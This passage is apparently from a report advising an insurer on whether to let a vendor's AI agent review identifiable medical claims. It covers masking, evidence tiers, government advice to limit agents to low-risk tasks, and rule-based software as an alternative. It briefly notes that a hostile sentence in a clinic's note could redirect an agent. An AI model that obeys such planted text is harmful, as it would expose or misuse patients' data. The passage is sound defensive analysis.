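Masking is usually the best first option because it also limits what the vendor's employees could misuse. The insurer could mask the claims that have no free-text notes, send only those, and leave the rest to its own staff. The agent would then check fewer claims, but Tier 2 evidence would be enough for the insurer to buy it.

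The insurer should consider the last option even if the vendor accepts every clause. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Reading identifiable medical claims is not such a task, and no annex makes the data less sensitive. The agencies' position is cautious, and an insurer may reasonably decide that a well-contained agent is worth the remaining risk. But it should first compare the agent with ordinary software. A program with fixed rules can catch many billing errors, such as codes that don't exist or can't appear together, and a hostile sentence in a clinic's note can't change what it does.
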